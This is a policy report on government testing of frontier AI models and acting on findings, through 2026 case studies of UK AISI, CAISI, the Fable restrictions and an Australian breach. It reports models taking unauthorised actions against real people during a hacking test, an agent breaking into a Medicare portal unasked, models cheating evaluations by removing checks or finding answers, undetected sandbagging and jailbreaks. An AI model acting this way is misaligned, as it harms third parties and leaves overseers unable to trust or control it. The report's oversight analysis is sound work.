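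The first six steps take 24 working days and the retest takes 5, which leaves Corvane one day to fix whatever the officials find. The test takes a total of 84 days of staff time, which costs about $134,000 at IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, assuming 220 working days a year.

The scope agreement should name the claim officials will test, the model version, the dates, and what the institute may publish. It should also state in advance which result would contradict the developer's claim. For Corvane, that could be a score of 50% or more once the questions look less like a test. Developers may have their own security conditions. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would recommend controls to outside testers for their riskier evaluations.

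Testing a version with reduced safeguards shows what the model can do, but to measure the safeguards, testers need the version that customers will use. They should also ask for the model's full written reasoning, which UK AISI did not have for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in its study *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

Preparing tasks can take longer than everything else if the institute starts from nothing. UK AISI used to adapt public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant hacks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and provide little evidence of how a model would fare against defenders. The institute therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest range so far took five months to build, according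 to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Testers repeat each task because the same model may succeed in one run and fail in the next. They also cap the number of tokens (word fragments) the model can read and write. A higher cap often raises the score, so a result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Tokens cost little compared with staff. The Decoder reports that a run of 100 million tokens on one of UK AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

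Someone also has to monitor the test runs. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

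This went on from 25 to 28 July, until the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They found no evidence of real harm, but nobody had been watching the evaluation itself as it ran. Errors in some prompts had also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. UK AISI is now adding live monitoring, checking that tasks are solvable, and requiring a reason for any internet access. Testers outside government face the same risk. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

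Comparing the results with the developer's claims takes the most staff time, because specialists have to check how the model reached its answers. If Corvane's model scored 57% in the new setting, it might have stopped hiding its ability or found the answers online.

Testers should privately send the developer the exact details of any weakness, so that it can fix the problem before others exploit it. Ministers and other departments need a shorter report with the finding, how sure the testers are, and what the test left out.

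A retest that only repeats the original attack will show whether the developer blocked that attack, but not whether a slightly different one still works. OpenAI set a reasonable model with Astra by rerunning ways around the safeguards that testers had found in earlier periods, then adding new rounds of attack. Even with this broader testing, safeguards rarely hold against every attack. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the time UK AISI needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. But the institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

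### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two ways in which UK AISI tested Anthropic's model in April 2026. One used expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, on which the model succeeded 73% of the time, with an average of five runs and up to 50 million tokens a run. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

The second test used a range called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps in three of them and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to finish another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about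 its skill with industrial ones.

In December UK AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the institute built it with the security company SpecterOps and did not plant any attack route. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

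| Model | Range | Attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 10 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11, plus one that an infrastructure fault cut short | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 | 12 |

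The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Those for the newer Mythos Preview come from Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and the Astra counts come from Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Each version of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts at The Last Ones. If the two were equally good at it, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as three successes against six more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and both Astra models succeeded in every attempt they finished.

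The runs were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so twelve runs cost roughly $2,000. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

OpenAI claimed in its system card that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance. Zero Energy supports part of this claim. The network was well protected by the standards of earlier ranges, but it was small, had no human defenders, and had one important protection turned off. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

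It also matters which version of a model is tested. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company released the model with stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about what customers can do with the model, but stricter safeguards do not change what the model can do if they fail.

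### CAISI's evaluations and the cheating problem

CAISI has published much less about its tests of American models. NIST's May 2026 announcement gave a total of more than 40 evaluations without listing the models, the number of runs or the results. It said the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but gave no example of one. The announcement shows that CAISI has had plenty of practice, but not how good its tests were or whether any of them contradicted a developer's claims.

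CAISI has been more open about its methods. In late 2025 it described using a language model to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, with staff checking each successful case. It found two kinds of cheating. In some runs, a model got hold of the solution. On a set of 40 hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 did this three times by finding published answers online, and the older o3 did it once. In other runs, a model satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the task. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 programming tasks this way, for example by removing a check from the code instead of fixing the fault.

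Such cases were rare on most of the tests, but a few can distort the score on a small test. One set had 15 tasks, each requiring a model to exploit a particular known flaw, and at least three of the tasks had loopholes that several models found. A model that passed those three only through the loopholes would have a score 20 percentage points too high. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

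UK AISI found attempts at cheating in every model it examined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. At that rate, if runs are independent, a test of 12 runs has an 84% chance of including at least one attempt. Models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often left it out. UK AISI therefore has people read the transcripts for every capability result it publishes. Reading them delays results, but skipping this step can be worse. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

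### What testing cannot settle

A high score proves that a model has an ability if a check finds no cheating, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the model may have needed more tokens, better tools or an incentive to perform well. If testers find nothing dangerous in four weeks, longer testing could still find something. Extra computing power lets an institute run more attempts at once, but people still have to read them, and UK AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time to verify their results.

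Models may also recognise a test, and hiding the signs is hard. In a trial that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who one of its operators was. Corvane's table recorded the runs in which the model wrote that it was probably in a test, but it would miss any in which the model noticed and did not write it down. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI did not present this as something Astra does unprompted, but the ability weakens testers' main method for spotting test recognition, which is to read the model's written reasoning.

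Claims about what happens inside a company are harder to test from outside. OpenAI says that it encrypts saved versions of Astra and monitors everything the model does with tools, and that the system alerts people who can stop the work. A tester who sends questions to the model cannot find out whether anyone answers those alerts at night. An inspector could find out by checking the logs, interviewing the staff on duty and running an unannounced drill. Testers can also check some internal safeguards if the company agrees. In July 2026, UK AISI reported on its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that frontier developers use on their own models.

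### Outside evaluators in place of government staff

Companies and nonprofits already do some of this work. Scale AI, which builds tests for businesses and governments, worked with CAISI to develop 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses, then tested about 30 models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. Scale keeps the data private.

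CAISI did not have to write the 600 questions under this arrangement, but it still needed its own staff. It chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The work was also slow, and the first test was published about 20 months after the partnership was announced. There is also a conflict of interest to manage, because Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

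Commercial testers are useful as a second opinion. The security company Irregular ran its own long hacking scenarios on Astra. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for Sol, which agrees with UK AISI's finding of a large increase. An official needs to know how both tests work to see that they agree, and to notice that Irregular found almost no change in the model's ability to evade detection.

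Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see what ordinary testers can't, including logs and models in internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to them in September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators are better suited to checking a company's internal practice than any test of a finished model. But they tell the government nothing new if they may speak only to the company, so their value to officials depends on terms that the companies would have to accept: who selects and pays the evaluators, whether they can report to the government without the company's approval, and whether the company can remove them.

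The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to reduce developers' control over their audits. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so those developers would no longer choose their own. The paper also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions make federal agencies less independent and expert, and that neutral private auditors under government oversight would therefore be safer than agency testers alone.

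Assigning auditors would remove one temptation for them to be lenient, but a clearinghouse without evaluation designers might accredit firms based on their paperwork. Because the fees are voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can also decline to take part.

Critics of all these arrangements, including government testing by agreement, object that companies control access. A developer decides who sees the model, which version, and for how long, and it may not invite back a tester whose findings embarrass it. UK AISI published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic kept its next model out of the institute's pre-release tests in September. The timing does not prove that the two events are connected, but testers deciding what to publish will have noticed it.

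OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that a tester can publish unfavourable results and keep its access. UK AISI published the supply-chain results on 28 September, less than a month after Astra went on sale, and still received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. A developer also benefits from a tester known to publish bad news, because that tester's praise is more credible.

Officials can also test a model without the developer's invitation once it is public. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) within days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. But officials testing a closed model this way would have only the version with its safeguards on.

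Only legal power fully answers the objection that testing depends on the developer's goodwill. The European Commission has this power under Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it appoint outside experts to test a model. But its own staff would still need to know enough to ask why a model that scored 44% in the company's report scored 57% in the experts' test.

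## Turning a technical finding into a government decision

Suppose officials retest Corvane's model before its release and it scores 57%. They can now show that Corvane's report was wrong, but the model will still go on sale unless someone acts. In the invented example, two offices disagreed about whose problem it was and agreed to meet in week seven. A government can avoid this by settling four things before it knows whose model is involved:

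1. A threshold. Officials write down which result calls for a response, such as a score of 50% or more in a setting that looks unlike a test.
2. A named decision-maker. One official decides, a named deputy stands in, and everyone else advises.
3. A deadline. Testing and reporting back take 24 of the 30 working days before release, so the decision has to come in the last six. The rule should also state what happens if nobody decides in time, because otherwise the release simply goes ahead.
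4. A range of responses, from private advice to an order that holds the model back.

A government that has only a drastic response will tend to use it too often or too late. Suppose that releasing Corvane's model without extra safeguards would cause $2 billion of harm on average if the model really has the dangerous ability, and none if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that it does. A response that costs C and prevents a share r of the harm then has a net benefit of r × p × $2 billion − C. With these invented costs, the best response depends on p:

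| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 0% | Below 0.5% |
| Advise the company privately | $1 million | 10% | 0.5% to 1.4% |
| Require a filter on dangerous biology | $20 million | 80% | 1.4% to 60% |
| Hold the model back until Corvane fixes it | $200 million | 95% | Above 60% |

If the government can only hold the model back or do nothing, it should hold the model back once p passes about 10.5%. Below that, it leaves in place risks that a filter would have reduced cheaply. Between 10.5% and 60%, it keeps a model off the market that it could have released with a filter. Nobody can estimate the harm this precisely, but officials can at least argue about the figures before they know which company will gain or lose.

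### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without having settled any of this. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos, which has fewer, to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The documented part of the story comes mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and letters from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Much of the rest comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

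| Date | Documents and named statements | Unnamed sources only |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The NSA is already pressing for emergency export controls |
| 11 June | | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that his researchers have bypassed Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic disables both models for all customers | Lutnick acts at President Trump's direction |
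| 12 to 30 June | Anthropic trains a new classifier, and CAISI tests the old and new safeguards | CAISI and the NSA reject the first fixes, and agency heads gradually approve later ones |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets Mythos return to some US organisations | |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls, and Fable returns the next day | |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of 12 June. An administration official says the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

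The Commerce Department had the power to issue the order, but CAISI, one of its offices, did not. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to particular customers in China but had never sent one this broad. Access by a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the letter covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

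It is also unclear how serious the finding was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its older Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. The government did not publish its order or its reasons at the time, so outsiders had no official evidence to weigh against Anthropic's.

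The bypass may not have been the only reason for the controls. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. An official who already distrusted Anthropic would probably have needed less evidence to act against it.

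### How much CAISI's tests counted

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but did not name the agency. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Neither round of testing appears to have prompted the restrictions. The government acted a day after a call from the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. An unnamed US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention, so it is unclear whether it had any results before Lutnick sent his letter.

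The tests seem to have mattered more when the government was deciding whether to lift the controls. The same official said that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and that this led to further fixes. Officials have a reason to describe a messy dispute as a technical process, but Anthropic's account partly matches this one. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones, its tests gave little support for taking Fable off the market.

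CAISI could have cleared this up by publishing its results, but the administration had reportedly told it that month to stop publishing. The public therefore knows CAISI's verdict mainly from the company it was evaluating. Senator Budd's office (2026) asked two White House officials in a letter of 26 June to allow publication where possible.

Lutnick's formal reason for withdrawing the controls was based on an evaluation of "diversion risks" by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency, rather than on CAISI's work. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter in which he cites the evaluation. Diversion means that a product reaches someone who should not have it. An export-control agency would naturally consider that risk, but it is a separate question from whether a safeguard works.

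Both sides would have had less to argue about with an agreed measure of severity. Anthropic points out that governments have no common standard for when to act on a jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
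- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could discover it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion, because cheaper models could do the same work. With a scale like this, Lutnick would have known what to ask before he sent the letter, but not what score justifies a restriction. It would also be unwise to let developers score jailbreaks of their own models. CAISI could do the scoring, provided someone was required to take its score into account.

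### The executive order and the delay of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary testing process for models that are good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the process together within 60 days, by 1 August. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's assistant for science and technology; and the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the rejected May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultation.

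The order assigns only one decision to a named official, the NSA's director, who decides which models developers may choose to submit for early government access. It doesn't specify who decides what to do if the tests go badly, or what the options are. It also covers only hacking, so Corvane's biology score would not trigger anything under it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the government's approval process was in place. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to the source, Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

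OpenAI confirmed that it limited the launch at the government's request. It told Fortune (2026) that the first users were customers the government had approved, and that in practice it sent officials names and they gave feedback. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports that the public release followed on 9 July, after further government tests. It also cites an Axios report, based on a person familiar with the process, that the Commerce Department had approved the release.

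The White House denied that the government had approved any release. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an unnamed official says that no such permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. Yet about a week earlier, Lutnick had written publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

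Legally, both statements can be true, because Fable was under a licensing requirement and GPT-5.6 was not. But the government had shut down a rival's product only two weeks before its request to OpenAI, and ignoring that request would have been reckless. The government got much of the effect of a licensing system without having to name the official who decided, the test the model passed, or the date by which OpenAI could expect an answer. The next developer could learn very little from the case about what its own model would have to do.

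### Britain's links between departments

UK AISI cannot hold back a model either, but its ties to the National Cyber Security Centre make it easier for its findings to reach the people who deal with the consequences. Transformer reports that the institute also contributes to regulators' work. In September 2025, the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so he would have known which officials needed to see a finding about hacking and what they could do with it.

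These links let the institute's technical work and the official response develop together. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by 15 April McCann (2026) had reported the institute's test results in *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. The National Cyber Security Centre could use those results to advise companies on their defences.

Officials responded to Mythos partly by looking beyond CAISI for expertise. *The Mythos Boomerang*, a commentator's chronology, lists the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence as the bodies proposed in early May to oversee new models. CAISI announced its agreements with three more developers the next day. Involving the NSA made sense because it knows far more about hacking than CAISI does. But the government would have lost less time if it had also settled how the two would work together,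 since both ended up examining the same fixes to Fable.

Britain's process for acting on a technical finding still ends in advice. That may be tolerable for a finding about hacking, since companies can patch their software, but advice to the public would do much less against a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In Australia, information about a breach by an OpenAI agent arrived late and went to the wrong place. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an unreleased AI agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament in November. It reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health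 insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed the public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agency first noticed the message the next afternoon, a Friday, during a routine check of the inbox. Its security staff began checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.

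| Period | Days | What happened with the information |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | The evidence sat in OpenAI's records until its review found it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew and did not tell the government |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Services Australia found the email, confirmed the flaw and shut the portal |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | The news reached the responsible minister, then the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
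| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The government prepared to tell the public |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 88 days between the break-in and the closure of the portal. The government took the other five days and could have acted faster if someone had been watching the inbox, but its technical staff did their part well.

The documents also show a different problem, with how officials judged the incident. They rated its impact "low", and the written briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said it had no regulatory implications. That was reasonable by the usual measure for a cyber incident, the amount of sensitive data exposed, but an AI agent doing ordinary research had broken into a government system without being asked to. Six days after the briefing, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate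 inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that he called it "unacceptable" and had complained to Altman himself. A severity scale for AI incidents would need to consider what the model did and whether anyone had told it to, as well as what data it took.

The people most likely to see this were at Australia's AI Safety Institute. They heard on the ninth day, and only because someone in Gallagher's office texted the agency's head of cybersecurity to ask whether he had involved them. He replied that he had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem. The office suggested briefing the institute soon, since people would ask when it had found out. A standing rule that any report from an AI developer also goes to the institute would have required only forwarding an email.

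OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The hearing took evidence but did not deliver a verdict. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. He said the company had waited to understand the facts better, and that it should have sent partial information sooner. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had reached data on at least five government websites in Australia.

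KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation for the choice of inbox. Staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts instead of ministers. He also said that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but the only evidence is one case and the company's own account. The federal government was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

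### Whether political will is the real limit

One could conclude from the American case that governments have enough technical skill and lack only the political will to use it. CAISI had capable staff and access to the model, but the president's advisers had more influence. Once Trump wanted to act, his administration took a leading model off the market about a day after Jassy's call, without a new law or a finished testing process. Bullock told Transformer that CAISI's budget may also change little until a frightening incident suddenly makes politicians want a stronger institute.

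But June 2026 is also the best evidence against this view. The government was willing to act, and it acted on a finding that outside experts considered unremarkable. A quick comparison between Fable and weaker models would have shown whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Anthropic said it had confirmed by 12 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of capability, so a government laboratory with Amazon's report could probably have checked this before Lutnick sent his letter. If the comparison had shown that the bypass did give attackers something new, the letter would have been much easier to defend.

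Australian politicians also acted promptly. Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting on the day her advisers first heard of the breach. Most of the delay came before any politician knew. The government caused part of the delay because nobody was monitoring an inbox and it had no rule about whom to tell.

Missing rules are partly a failure of will, since a government can choose to write them. A president who agrees to a threshold in advance loses some freedom to favour one company or punish another, and Trump's order avoids any such commitment. Governments have been readier to act in a crisis than to bind themselves beforehand. But even a willing government would need technical staff to write the rule, because a minister cannot choose between thresholds of 50% and 30% without someone who can explain what a model with each score can do.

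## Keeping the work going through changes of administration

In the last version of the invented example, a government lost track of Corvane's promise after an election, a merger and a resignation. Since 2023 the US institute has had to keep its work going through a change of president, two name changes and at least four heads. Much of the disruption came in 2026, without a change of president.

### The reporting duty of 2023

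On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A company that was training such a model, or planned to, had to tell the government:

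- how it was training the model and protecting that work from theft and sabotage;
- who owned the weights and how the company secured them;
- how the model had performed in red-teaming tests.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun collecting the information. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the reporting threshold, so the first reports probably described plans more than finished models.

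In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have told the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer its follow-up questions. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. If Corvane's model had been large enough, officials would have heard about it before training began, instead of six weeks before its release.

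The department had not finished the rule when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day. The reporting duty had applied for less than a year. A finished rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take public comments. But Congress can quickly overturn rules that an outgoing administration completes in its last months, and the new president could have told the bureau not to enforce this one.

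Trump's revocation gave no instructions about the reports the government already held. Federal records law forbids officials to destroy such documents without the National Archives' approval, and the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to disclose confidential answers without authority. The reports are therefore probably still in the department's files, but it is unclear whether anyone uses them, or whether CAISI's staff, who work in a different part of the department, may read them. They could still be useful. When the same bureau evaluated the "diversion risks" of Anthropic's models in June 2026, for example, an account of how the company secured its weights in 2024 would have shown what had changed since.

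### How the institute survived 2025

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST under powers it already had, not under Executive Order 14110, so revoking the order left the institute in place. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, the same month its probationary staff faced possible dismissal.

The institute's agreements with developers also survived, because the companies had signed with the agency rather than with Biden's appointees personally. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The AI Security Institute lists a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1, published in December 2024, about a month before Trump took office. Anthropic kept working with both governments' testers in 2025.

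In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and changed its purpose. He presented this as an end to using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to NIST, the centre is now supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries and tries to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

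In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: adoption of AI in the US economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment of American AI, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment clearly covers the dangers of American models. An official who suspected that Corvane's model was hiding its abilities would have had to present this as a security problem. CAISI's staff evidently did something similar, since under the new mission they published their research on models that cheat in tests.

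The new purpose may have saved the institute. An administration that had just revoked Biden's AI order had little reason to keep an office with "safety" in its name, but it did want to know how far ahead of China American developers were. The same staff could use many of the same tests to assess both safety and the American lead.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He had worked for Anthropic, and some officials believed the administration's feud with the company led to his removal, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried. Chris Fall, an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary, replaced him.

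Fall was in charge when CAISI announced its three new testing agreements in May, after renegotiating the two older ones. He said in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that the agreements would help CAISI "scale" its work "at a critical moment". White House officials soon told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed the executive order on testing models for hacking skills. The department did not explain the timing of the removal, but the order does. Removing the announcement did not end the agreements, and the White House could not take down Microsoft's own account of its agreement with CAISI, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

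The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, after three months in the post. An official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was already considering candidates for the permanent job. CAISI still had no permanent director on 8 November, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

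The turnover did less harm than it might have because the technical staff were steadier. Paul Christiano, who became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, was still there in mid-2026. A developer's engineers could keep working with people who knew their earlier models. But Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and an acting head is in a weak position to resist when the White House tells the centre to stop publishing.

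### The halt to publication

Hindustan Times reports that in early June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for model testing to give more weight to security, and some officials saw the halt as Cairncross's attempt to gain control over that testing. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

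A detailed report on what a model can do may help an attacker choose a tool, and the government was designing a classified process for the same subject. These are security reasons for the halt, but CAISI could have withheld dangerous details from individual reports, as developers do, without stopping the series.

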